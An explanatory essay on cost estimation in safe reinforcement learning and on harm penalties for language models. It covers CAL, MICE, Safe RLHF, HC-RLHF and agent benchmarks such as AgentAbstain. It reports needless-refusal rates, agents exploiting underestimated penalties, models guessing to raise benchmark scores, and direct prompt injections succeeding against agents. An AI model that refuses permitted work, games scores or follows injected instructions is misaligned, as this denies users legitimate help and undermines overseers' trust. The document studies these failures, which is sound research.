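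Suppose that five streets lead from the robot's depot, each to a different yard with five routes, and that all 25 routes have a true risk of 2.5%. Without discounting, the prediction at each yard's entrance settles at that yard's lowest risk estimate, which averages 1.63%. The robot then picks the lowest of the five entrance estimates, which averages 1.03%. At the depot it therefore expects to gain about 0.48 a trip, nearly as much as the correct prediction for a yard with a 1% risk. This example assumes no new estimation error at the depot. A neural network would add some, and the robot would then select among those errors too.

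Many deep-learning agents shift their policies gradually towards actions with lower predicted cost, without ever calculating this minimum. This still favours underestimates. Wu and colleagues note that it happens when the penalty weight is above zero. At zero, the agent ignores predicted cost, so it doesn't select for errors in it.

They also argue that errors in cost do more damage than errors in reward. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward predictions as long as they rank its actions correctly, but it has to compare predicted cost with a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 2%, and the robot updates its penalty weight using the critic's prediction instead of the recorded collisions. With a step size of 1,000, a true cost of 2.5% should raise the weight by 5, but a prediction of 1.63% lowers it by 3.7. The weight falls even though the robot is over budget. This can also happen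 during a lucky period with few collisions, but here more trips help only if they change the critic's prediction.

### Adding a margin for disagreement

Wu and colleagues looked for the bias in SAC-Lag, a standard deep-learning agent with an adaptive penalty weight. They ran its current policy for 100 test episodes at a time and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated cost and the agent was poor at keeping to its budget. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it also learns from records made under earlier versions of its policy. This reduces the data it needs but makes the critic less accurate, because the old records don't match what the agent does now.

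Their remedy, CAL, uses an upper bound for cost, again the mean of several critics' estimates plus k times their standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation correctly measures the error as 0.75 percentage points in the five-route example. With k = 0.5, the value CAL uses on nearly every task, the lowest estimate rises on average from 1.63% to 2.00%, just above break-even. With k = 2, it rises to 3.13%. But with k = 2, a single route with a true risk of 1% would be rated 2.5% on average, so the robot would usually avoid it and give up 0.49 a trip.

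CAL also changes how strongly the penalty acts near the budget. If λ is the usual weight, d the budget, Ĉ the raised cost estimate and b a constant, the agent trains with the weight

max(0, λ + b(Ĉ − d))

With λ = 20, b = 10 and a budget of 5, an estimate of 6 gives a weight of 30 and an estimate of 4 gives a weight of 10. The agent turns back sooner when it goes over the budget and becomes less cautious sooner when it is under. Wu and colleagues intend this to keep the policy in one region long enough to gather plenty of data there. The critics then agree more closely and the margin shrinks, as it did on the two tasks where the researchers tracked it.

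In simulated navigation and running tasks, with six training runs each, CAL reached the same reward as three other off-policy methods with fewer samples and fewer violations. The comparison somewhat favours CAL because on most tasks it made 20 learning updates per environment step, more than the other methods made by default. In a check on two tasks, extra updates raised the other methods' rewards but didn't help them stay within their budgets.

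Without the margin for disagreement, the agent committed many more violations, and on two tasks where a robot has to press the right button, it never learned to stay within its budget. A larger margin generally lowered cost, but too large a margin also limited reward. Similarly, a large b made training more stable but slowed the gain in reward.

On one of the button tasks, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of recorded costs, which makes cost hard to learn. This is a serious weakness for rare harms, because critics trained on almost no collisions may produce similar estimates that are too low.

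CAL also did well outside simulation, in a system that bids for advertising space. The system had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return, and it could update its policy only once a week. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks. In the last week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method and missed the target return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5%. A miss rate of about one in six may be tolerable in advertising, but the trial provides little evidence of how well CAL would prevent harms that ought to be rare.

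### Remembering where harm happened

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) later found the same bias in methods that learn only from the current policy's data. They compared the critic's predicted cost with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The prediction was consistently lower than the average during training, both for CPO, an established method, and for the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues.

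Gao and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the selection of low cost estimates. Their measurements show that the predictions were too low, but selection may not be the only reason. A critic starts training with arbitrary values, which they note in their appendix are likely to be below the true cost in dangerous regions. The critic would therefore underestimate the cost in those regions for a while even without this selection.

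Their remedy, MICE, raises predictions only near places where harm has already happened. It stores states that had a cost above zero and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory. A stored state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the sum. Before rescaling, ten stored states identical to the new one give an extra cost of 3.2. Ten at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give only 0.1. The critic's target then becomes

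c + βm + γC(s′, a′)

where m is the extra cost and β sets its influence. After each update, β rises if the critic has underestimated cost and falls if it has overestimated it. The method can't know the true cost, so it uses the discounted cost that the current policy actually incurs.

The rule also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, that factor is below 1% by the 500th update, so the memory's influence fades whether or not the critic has become accurate. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the predictions converge to the true costs. The proof also assumes a table with one entry per state and action, and infinitely many visits to each, including those in which a robot drives into a cart.

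MICE's memory may also protect less against forgetting than the danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues, which never deletes a catastrophe. MICE fills its memory with unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, so a robot that stops colliding may gradually lose its examples of collisions.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six runs per method. MICE stayed within the limit throughout training on all the running tasks and reduced violations on the navigation tasks. They report rewards similar to or higher than those of the other methods. On some tasks another method earned more reward by exceeding the limit, so part of the difference was reward that the agent should not have collected. MICE also takes more computing time because it searches its memory for every training state.

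One test replaced the memory with a constant. Adding 3, 5 or 15 to every cost prediction lowered the agent's reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. The five-route example suggests one reason. Raising every estimate by the same amount may keep the robot out of the yard, but if it does go in, it still picks the same route, the one whose cost it underestimates most.

Gao and colleagues also trained two critics and used the higher of their predictions, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to the similarity between the two networks, but even independent critics would leave some. If the robot takes the higher of two independent estimates for each of its five routes and then picks the route with the lowest result, that result averages about 2.2%. This is high enough to keep the robot out of the yard on average, but still below the true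 2.5%.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

A robot that crosses the yard eventually learns that it chose badly. If it makes another 430 trips on the route that looked safest, its average estimate rises from 1.63% to 2.06%, above break-even. Getting this correction means about 120 in expected losses. A robot that learns offline doesn't get the correction, because going through the same records again adds no new collisions.

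The errors are also likely to be larger. Suppose the records come from human drivers who always slow down at the crossing point. They contain no fast crossings, so the critic has to estimate the penalty for one from the slow crossings, nearly all of which went well. Fast crossings save time, and a robot trained on these records may learn to make them. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common failure, in which over-optimistic predictions lead agents to exploit gaps in a dataset.

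One response is to keep the agent's actions close to those in the records. Guo and colleagues first train a diffusion model, a type of network that generates data by removing noise step by step, to imitate the recorded actions. They then penalise the policy for choosing actions that are unlikely under the model. While training the critic, they also raise its predictions for the actions the policy prefers, because an agent tends to choose actions whose penalties are underestimated.

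A policy close to the recorded behaviour provably can't cost much more than that behaviour did, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, total discounted cost can't exceed 100. Yet the bound allows an increase of about 141 when the policy diverges from the recorded behaviour by only 0.0001, even if one of the bound's two terms is zero.

An agent that stays close to the records also repeats the mistakes in them. On the four running tasks, an agent that simply imitated the records incurred between 4 and 19 times the permitted cost. The full method stayed within the limit but earned between 5% and 12% less reward than the imitator. Its safety must therefore come mostly from how it handles cost rather than from staying close to the records.

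Tao and colleagues instead make the critic pessimistic about dangerous and unfamiliar actions. They score each record by the largest discounted cost in later steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision ten steps ahead gives a score of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Records that score above a threshold count as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5, that includes roughly the last 13 steps before a collision. A generative model then generates more examples, some of them unsafe and some unlike anything in the data. Training pushes the predicted cost of these examples above one limit and their predicted reward below another.

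Across nine simulated tasks, the method averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08, where a cost of 1 is the permitted limit. Among rival methods with an average cost below 1, the highest reward was 0.56, at a cost of 0.81. Tao and colleagues also varied the threshold, which shows how much the extra safety reduces reward.

| Threshold for "unsafe" | Car driving in a circle (reward / cost) | Four-legged runner (reward / cost) |
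|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

No single threshold was best for both the runner and the car. For the runner, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50 removed nearly all the cost and little of the reward. Lowering it further to 0.30 removed the remaining cost, which was already far below the limit, but halved the reward. The car already met its limit at 0.75, so the stricter setting of 0.50 reduced its reward by a third for safety that the limit didn't require.

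The rankings of methods in these two papers call for some caution, because their results for the rival method CPQ differ widely. On a simulated one-legged hopper, Guo and colleagues report a cost of 0, while Tao and colleagues report more than 15 times the limit. On a simulated cheetah, Guo and colleagues report nearly 15 times the limit, while Tao and colleagues report a cost within the limit. Differences this large suggest that a method's score depends heavily on its settings and on the training run.

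### Which errors survive

An agent that searches for actions with low penalties will find actions whose penalties are mistakenly low. The more options it has and the better it searches, the larger the errors it finds. This suggests that penalties will be too small for the actions the agent chooses.

The hot stove effect supports the opposite conclusion. An agent whose penalty is too small keeps making the trips that correct it, while one whose penalty is too large avoids the trips that would. After enough experience, most of the remaining errors should therefore be penalties that are too large. A designer who fixes the penalty whenever a robot exploits it adds to this tendency, because he sees the collisions but seldom notices a trip that the robot needlessly avoided.

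Both arguments can be true of the same robot. It may be too willing to cross one yard while it keeps avoiding three others that it should cross. The argument that penalties end up too small concerns the action the agent is about to take, and it holds when the agent has many options and the errors in its estimates are large compared with the real differences between those options. It is strongest when the agent learns from fixed records, when new options keep appearing, or when the first accident does irreparable damage.

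The argument for large penalties concerns the errors left after learning, so it assumes that the agent survives its mistakes, the system records the harm, and the critic learns from it before conditions change. This learning is slow when harm is rare. At a risk of 2.5% per trip, the robot collides once every 40 trips on average, and 430 trips are enough to correct a typical underestimate. If collisions were a hundred times rarer and about a hundred times more damaging, the choice would matter just as much, but a comparable correction would take about 43,000 trips.

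### Hazards with no recorded cost

Selection matters only if the critic already predicts some harm. Suppose that forklifts use the yard at night and the robot has worked there only by day, so no forklift collision has raised the critic's predictions. If the critic keeps a separate entry for each situation, starting at zero, it still predicts zero for the night shift, and the penalty is zero whatever its weight. A neural network will instead extrapolate from daytime trips, and its prediction may be reasonable or badly wrong.

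MICE offers little help here, because its extra cost is small for any state far from the ones in its memory. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets in fields such as driving, where collecting new unsafe examples would be too expensive. With records from another company's night shift, the robot could learn that forklifts are dangerous before it meets one. The method of Tao and colleagues could also make the robot avoid the yard at night, but only because the situation is unfamiliar, so the robot would avoid an empty yard at night too.

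A penalty can also be too small because the cost signal fails to record a hazard, even if the robot meets it every day. Suppose the robot often stops on a dropped kerb, and wheelchair users have to go round it through the traffic. Its bumper touches nobody, so the system records no cost. More trips will not correct the critic's prediction that stopping there is harmless, and they may increase its confidence in that prediction. If the kerb is also the quickest place to unload, training will teach the robot to stop there more often.

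Partial recording can be just as misleading. If the yard's true collision risk is 2.5% but the bumper misses half the collisions, the robot's estimate settles at 1.25%, below the break-even rate. Over 10,000 trips, the robot would calculate an expected gain of 3,625 from its records, but the true expected result is a loss of 2,750.

The two studies of underestimation, by Wu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, could not have detected this kind of error because both calculated the "true" cost by adding up recorded costs in test episodes. A critic that perfectly predicts an incomplete record has no bias by that measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that costs recorded outside a simulator may be inaccurate, and they propose storing states by their expected total cost over many steps, so that one odd reading matters less. That would help with random errors, but not with a bumper that never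 registers a wheelchair user in the road. To find that harm, the company needs a source other than the robot's own cost signal, such as complaints, camera footage or an inspector at the kerb.

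## How language models are trained on a learned harm penalty

The delivery robot's bumper detects many collisions, though it misses some harm. A language model, which generates text in reply to a request (the prompt), has no comparable sensor. Its answers often do harm later and elsewhere, such as when a reader takes the wrong dose of a medicine. Developers therefore have people or other language models judge how harmful the answers are, then train a cost model to predict those judgements. The cost model serves the same purpose as the robot's cost critic.

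A penalty learned this way reflects the labellers' errors. If a labeller doesn't know that a dose is dangerous, she marks the answer safe, and the cost model learns to give such answers a low penalty. If she marks every mention of knives as harmful, the language model may learn to avoid recipes. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, as with the robot at the dropped kerb. The cost model also has to extrapolate to kinds of answers that nobody labelled, as the robot's critic did for the night shift.

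### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each preference combines a judgement about helpfulness with one about harm. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a model might give full instructions, or it might refuse and mention the legal risks. The first answer is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so a labeller who can pick only one has to weigh helpfulness against harm.

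In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers judge helpfulness and harm separately. Labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harm. Agreement between labellers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Labellers therefore still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements used to train the cost model.

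The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. The cost model gives each answer a score C, and for each pair its training minimises

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

Answer 1 is the one the labellers ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer they marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term, the ranking part, is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other two terms, the safe-or-unsafe part, push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

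Suppose answer 1 is unsafe with a score of 1, and answer 2 is safe with a score of −1. The ranking part of the loss is 0.13 and the safe-or-unsafe part is 0.63. If both scores rise by 2, to 3 and 1, the ranking part stays at 0.13 because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The safe-or-unsafe part rises to 1.36 because the safe answer now has a positive score. This second part is needed to make zero the dividing line between safe and unsafe answers, which the ranking part can't do alone.

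The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a budget, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The penalty weight adjusts to keep the cost within this budget, as it did for the robot, based on a moving average of the cost.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each round they generated and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and retrained the language model. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and added the ones that exposed new weaknesses to their prompt set. This partly addresses the problem that a cost model covers only what its labellers saw.

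After three rounds, the share of harmful answers had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the model became safer just by refusing everything, though neither score shows how often it refused harmless requests.

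The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive weight, as judged by GPT-4.

Crowdworkers both labeled the training data and measured the final rate of harmful answers, so any harm they tend to overlook is missing from both the training and the test. The cost model's errors also matter more as the language model gives fewer harmful answers. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. If it were equally accurate on both kinds and 2.45% of answers were harmful, it would flag about 16% of answers, and only about one in eight of those would be harmful. Further training against its high scores would then mostly discourage harmless answers.

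### How safe answers can offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as keeping the cost C of every answer at or below 0. They then limit the average cost instead, because a limit on every answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same replacement for the same reason, explaining that a neural network would otherwise have to keep the cost of every possible answer below the limit. It also lists several other methods since Dai and colleagues' work that do the same.

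Suppose that two models each answer four prompts, and the budget is an average cost of −3.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −9 | −8 | −7 | +8 | −4 | Yes |
| Model B | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | No |

Model A passes with one seriously harmful answer in four, because its three very safe answers offset the harmful one. Model B fails although all its answers are safe. Both models would have met a budget of 0, so tightening it to −3 makes the outcome worse here by failing only the safe model. Model B could meet the new budget by making its safe answers more guarded, which would lower its average penalty without preventing any harm.

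The delivery robot can't offset a collision in this way because a clean trip has a cost of 0, not −9. A language model can offset a harmful answer because the ranking part of the loss keeps separating safe answers from each other, which pushes some of their costs far below zero. Counting every negative cost as zero would prevent this, giving Model A an average of 2 and Model B an average of 0.

### A margin and a final test

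An average measured on a limited number of answers can also be low by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. During training, their method, HC-RLHF, replaces the average cost with

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost

where K depends on the desired confidence and the amount of data. The trained model then takes a safety test on prompts kept out of training. The test calculates an upper confidence limit for the average cost, and the method releases the model only if that limit is within the budget. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

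For 90% confidence and m test answers, the upper limit is the average plus about 1.3 × standard deviation/√m. If a test of Model A used 40 answers in the proportions above, the limit would be about −2.5, and the model would fail. With 100 answers, the limit would be −3.1, and the model would pass even though a quarter of its answers are harmful. The test protects against an average that is low by luck, but not against one that is low because harmless answers offset harmful ones. The margin in training discourages a wide spread of penalties, but the guarantee comes from the final test.

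Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average harm penalty exceeds the allowed limit is at most a figure chosen in advance, such as 10%. They assume that the average penalty measured in testing is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. They acknowledge that the guarantee weakens when people rephrase requests to evade detection.

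A more basic weakness is that their cost model is trained without the safe-or-unsafe term of the loss. A pure ranking loss stays the same if 5 is added to every score, so training does not set zero at the labellers' boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee therefore applies to an average score whose zero point is arbitrary.

GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts from two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful for 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF answer more helpful for 30. For harmlessness, it favored HC-RLHF on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29. In 30 runs with a smaller model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the harm budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be 4%. But every candidate passed the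 safety test, so these runs don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. Another comparison ran each method once at each of five budgets. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to a plain limit on average cost, for developers who don't want to retrain their model. One version of the method generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. For example, an answer with a reward of 5 and a cost of 2 beats one with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1 when λ is 0.5, but loses when λ is 1. The method finds the weight λ from a small set of calibration prompts, and the paper warns that this weight may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those. Because the limit applies to the average, low-cost answers can again offset high-cost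 ones.

### A fixed penalty on the excess

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) change both the cost model and the penalty. They argue that rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because it is slightly worse than another safe answer. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels.

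This argument seems too strong for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which also includes both answers' safety labels in each comparison. Once a safe answer's score reaches zero, its label lowers the score at least as strongly as a comparison with a lower-scoring answer raises it. Pandit and colleagues' examples of actual mistakes are more convincing. In one, a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this harmless reply as unsafe, with a score of 0.80. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to sensitivity to phrases like "lock picking".

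Their own cost model is a classifier that learns only from safe-or-unsafe labels and gives a score between 0 and 1. It scored the locksmith answer at 0.05 and agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. However, Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The two classifiers had different training data, so it isn't clear how much of the later improvement comes from dropping the rankings.

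The labelling rule also adds some caution. Pandit and colleagues mark an answer unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention. An answer about lethal doses would be marked unsafe whether a pharmacist or a poisoner asked for it. The classifier may therefore predict these labels perfectly and still penalise answers that the pharmacist needs.

The new penalty applies only to the excess over the budget. Training maximises

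average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − budget)

with a fixed λ. A fixed weight on every unit of cost couldn't make the delivery robot reliably split its trips between the two routes, but with a penalty on the excess, any λ above 99 does so. Up to half its trips, the robot pays nothing for crossing, and beyond that it loses more than it earns.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps any excess over the budget small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 100. A model that exceeds the budget by more than 0.1 incurs a penalty of more than 10, which outweighs any possible gain in reward, so the best model never exceeds the budget by that much. The paper also allows negative rewards, in which case λ must be twice as large for this reasoning to hold. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and don't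 calculate the value that the theorem requires.

"Certifiable" still refers to the average harm score, not the score of each answer. With a budget of 0.3, a model whose four answers score 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 has an average of 0.25 and receives no penalty. Harmless answers can offset harmful ones less than in Safe RLHF, because no answer can score below 0. Pandit and colleagues considered limiting the score of every answer but expected this to make training brittle. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to get around its safety training.

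### Training agents to act or refuse

When a language model can use tools, for example to read files or send payments, a judge has to consider its actions as well as its final answer. An agent that opens a private file and then refuses to continue may give the same final answer as one that refused immediately. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains agents by comparing whole sequences of actions.

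In the MOSAIC method, the agent writes a plan, optionally writes a safety check, and then takes one of three actions, which are using a tool, answering or refusing. Refusing ends the task. For each training task the agent produces four sequences, and another language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A sequence gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, for a maximum of 3. Suppose that on a malicious task one sequence refuses at once, one refuses after opening a file, one does half the job and one finishes it. A judge that ranks them in that order gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens (words or parts of words). A turn of 800 tokens loses 1 point, which is the difference between winning and losing a comparison.

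The reward has no separate term for needless refusals. On a harmless task, a refusal scores badly only if the judge prefers another sequence that did the work. If all four sequences refuse, they tie at 1.5 points each, and the comparisons don't discourage refusing. An agent that refuses almost everything would therefore get little correction from these comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three small models on about 2,000 tasks, some harmful, some harmless and some that an agent could do either safely or unsafely. They then tested the models on other benchmarks. One, AgentHarm, pairs malicious tasks with similar harmless ones. Another, Agent Security Bench, includes direct prompt injections, in which an attacker adds instructions to the user's prompt.

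| Before → after training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Malicious tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Direct injections that succeed | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Harmless tasks completed (Agent Security Bench) | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

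Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. But in all three models, the refusal rates for malicious and harmless tasks rose or fell together, so part of the change is a general shift towards refusing more or less often. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well a model tells the tasks apart, grew from 61 to 72 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4, but shrank from 73 to 66 for Qwen3. Phi-4 became much more useful and somewhat less safe, and whether that is an overall improvement depends on how much harm its tools can do.

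The safety check can't explain much of the change in Qwen3, because the model wrote one on only 0.1% of turns after training. Qwen3's average turn on harmless tasks fell from 1,172 tokens to 262, so its higher completion rate may be due more to the length penalty, which discouraged long reasoning. Qwen2.5 wrote a check on 72% of turns, and training it without the check lowered its refusal rate on malicious tasks from 87% to 59%.

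Comparing sequences also worked better than scoring each one separately. With comparisons, Qwen2.5 refused 87% of malicious tasks, up from 79% with separate scores, and 42% of direct injections succeeded, down from 51%. On PrivacyLens, a test of whether agents reveal private information, the full method reduced leaks from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4, although Phi-4 also became less helpful. Another language model supplied the judgements in training, so the agent couldn't learn from them to avoid harms which that model didn't recognise.

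### Penalties tied to stated confidence

For factual questions, someone can often check the answer, so the penalty doesn't need to depend on an opinion about harm. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests set it at zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

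They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring a correct answer at 1, "I don't know" at 0 and a wrong answer at −t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, one with a 90% chance is worth 0, and one with an 80% chance is worth −1. This is the robot's break-even rule in another form. A gain of 1 and a loss of 9 give a break-even risk of 1/10, and the robot's loss of 50 corresponds to a threshold of about 98%.

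The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model is 95% confident on each of 100 questions but gets only 80 right. It answers them all and loses 100 points (80 − 20 × 9), although its confidence implied a gain of 50. Another model is 85% confident on each question but would get 95 right. It answers "I don't know" to all 100 and misses a gain of 50 points. Raising the penalty doesn't correct either model's confidence. At t = 0.96, the first model would stop answering these questions, but the second would need even higher confidence to answer.

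Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for benchmarks, where it can expose such errors. A tester can ask the same questions with confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the paper prints 2 instead of 3). If a model's answers don't become more accurate and less frequent as the threshold rises, it isn't adjusting its caution to the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration". The model has to answer only when it is confident enough, and doesn't need to state a probability.

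At any one threshold, a model loses as many points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. But the threshold is part of the instructions, so a developer who knows the application could set it at 50% for birthdays and 99% for doses, with penalties of 1 and 99 points.

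## How well language-model agents match caution to hazard

An agent that refuses every task never does any harm, so a test made up only of dangerous tasks would give it a perfect score. A test made up only of harmless tasks would give a perfect score to an agent that never refuses. To find out whether an agent's caution fits the hazard, testers need both kinds of task and a separate error rate for each:

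- needless refusal rate = acceptable tasks that the agent refuses ÷ all acceptable tasks
- unsafe action rate = tasks that the agent carries out but shouldn't ÷ all tasks that it shouldn't carry out

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two errors for chat, but it reports the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses instead of the share it answers.

Suppose a language model dispatches the delivery robot, and testers send the model 200 requests for a trip through the yard. For 100 of them, the yard is quiet and there is no risk, so each trip gains 1. For the other 100, the yard is busy and the collision risk is 5%, so each trip loses 1.55 on average.

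| Dispatcher | Quiet trips refused (of 100) | Busy trips sent (of 100) | Right decisions (of 200) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Never refuses | 0 | 100 | 100 | −55 |
| Bold | 10 | 20 | 170 | 59 |
| Careful | 40 | 5 | 155 | 52.25 |

The bold dispatcher earns slightly more than the careful one, but only at these stakes. If a busy trip lost 10 on average, the bold dispatcher would lose 110 and the careful one would still gain 10. The comparison also depends on how often the yard is busy. If it is busy for only one request in 100, over 10,000 requests the bold dispatcher refuses 990 good trips to prevent 80 bad ones. At a loss of 1.55 per bad trip, the robot would earn more if the dispatcher never refused.

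Earlier research on needless refusals dealt mostly with chat. XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of test prompts from 2024, contain harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *AGENTABSTAIN* that these tests showed safety training can make models refuse too often.

Attempts to reduce needless refusals can lead a model to give harmful answers, and vice versa. Chang and colleagues tried an existing method that adjusts a model's internal activity to change how it refuses. The adjusted model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, which it had done before, and gave a plan for robbing a casino, which it had previously refused to do. Their own system checks the model's first answer and changes it only if it conflicts with an estimate of how harmful the prompt is. The system can replace a harmful answer with a standard refusal, but to fix a needless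 refusal it relies on the same model to write a better answer.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

AgentAbstain is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. The agent should complete one task in each pair and hold back from the other, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail, which may be in the request, the tools or the simulated environment. In one pair, a user asks the agent to brief them on a draft law and confirm that the approved version dates from 2024. In the task where the agent should hold back, the date is 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official register.

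An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the tasks' content and acted with probability p would pass p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

In 166 pairs, the agent can spot the problem before it acts. The request may omit a necessary detail, be ambiguous, contradict itself or involve very high stakes, or the agent may lack the right tool. In the other 97, the problem appears only after work has begun, when a tool fails, two sources disagree or a new danger emerges. Recognising such a problem late can be as bad as missing it. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with no flight.

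Liu and colleagues tested 17 models that were available by May 2026.

| Model | Completed the task when it should | Held back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On average, the agents failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have completed and 40.9% of the tasks they should have held back from. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of pairs, but they made these two kinds of error in quite different proportions. A company that worries more about unsafe actions than about lost work might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.7.

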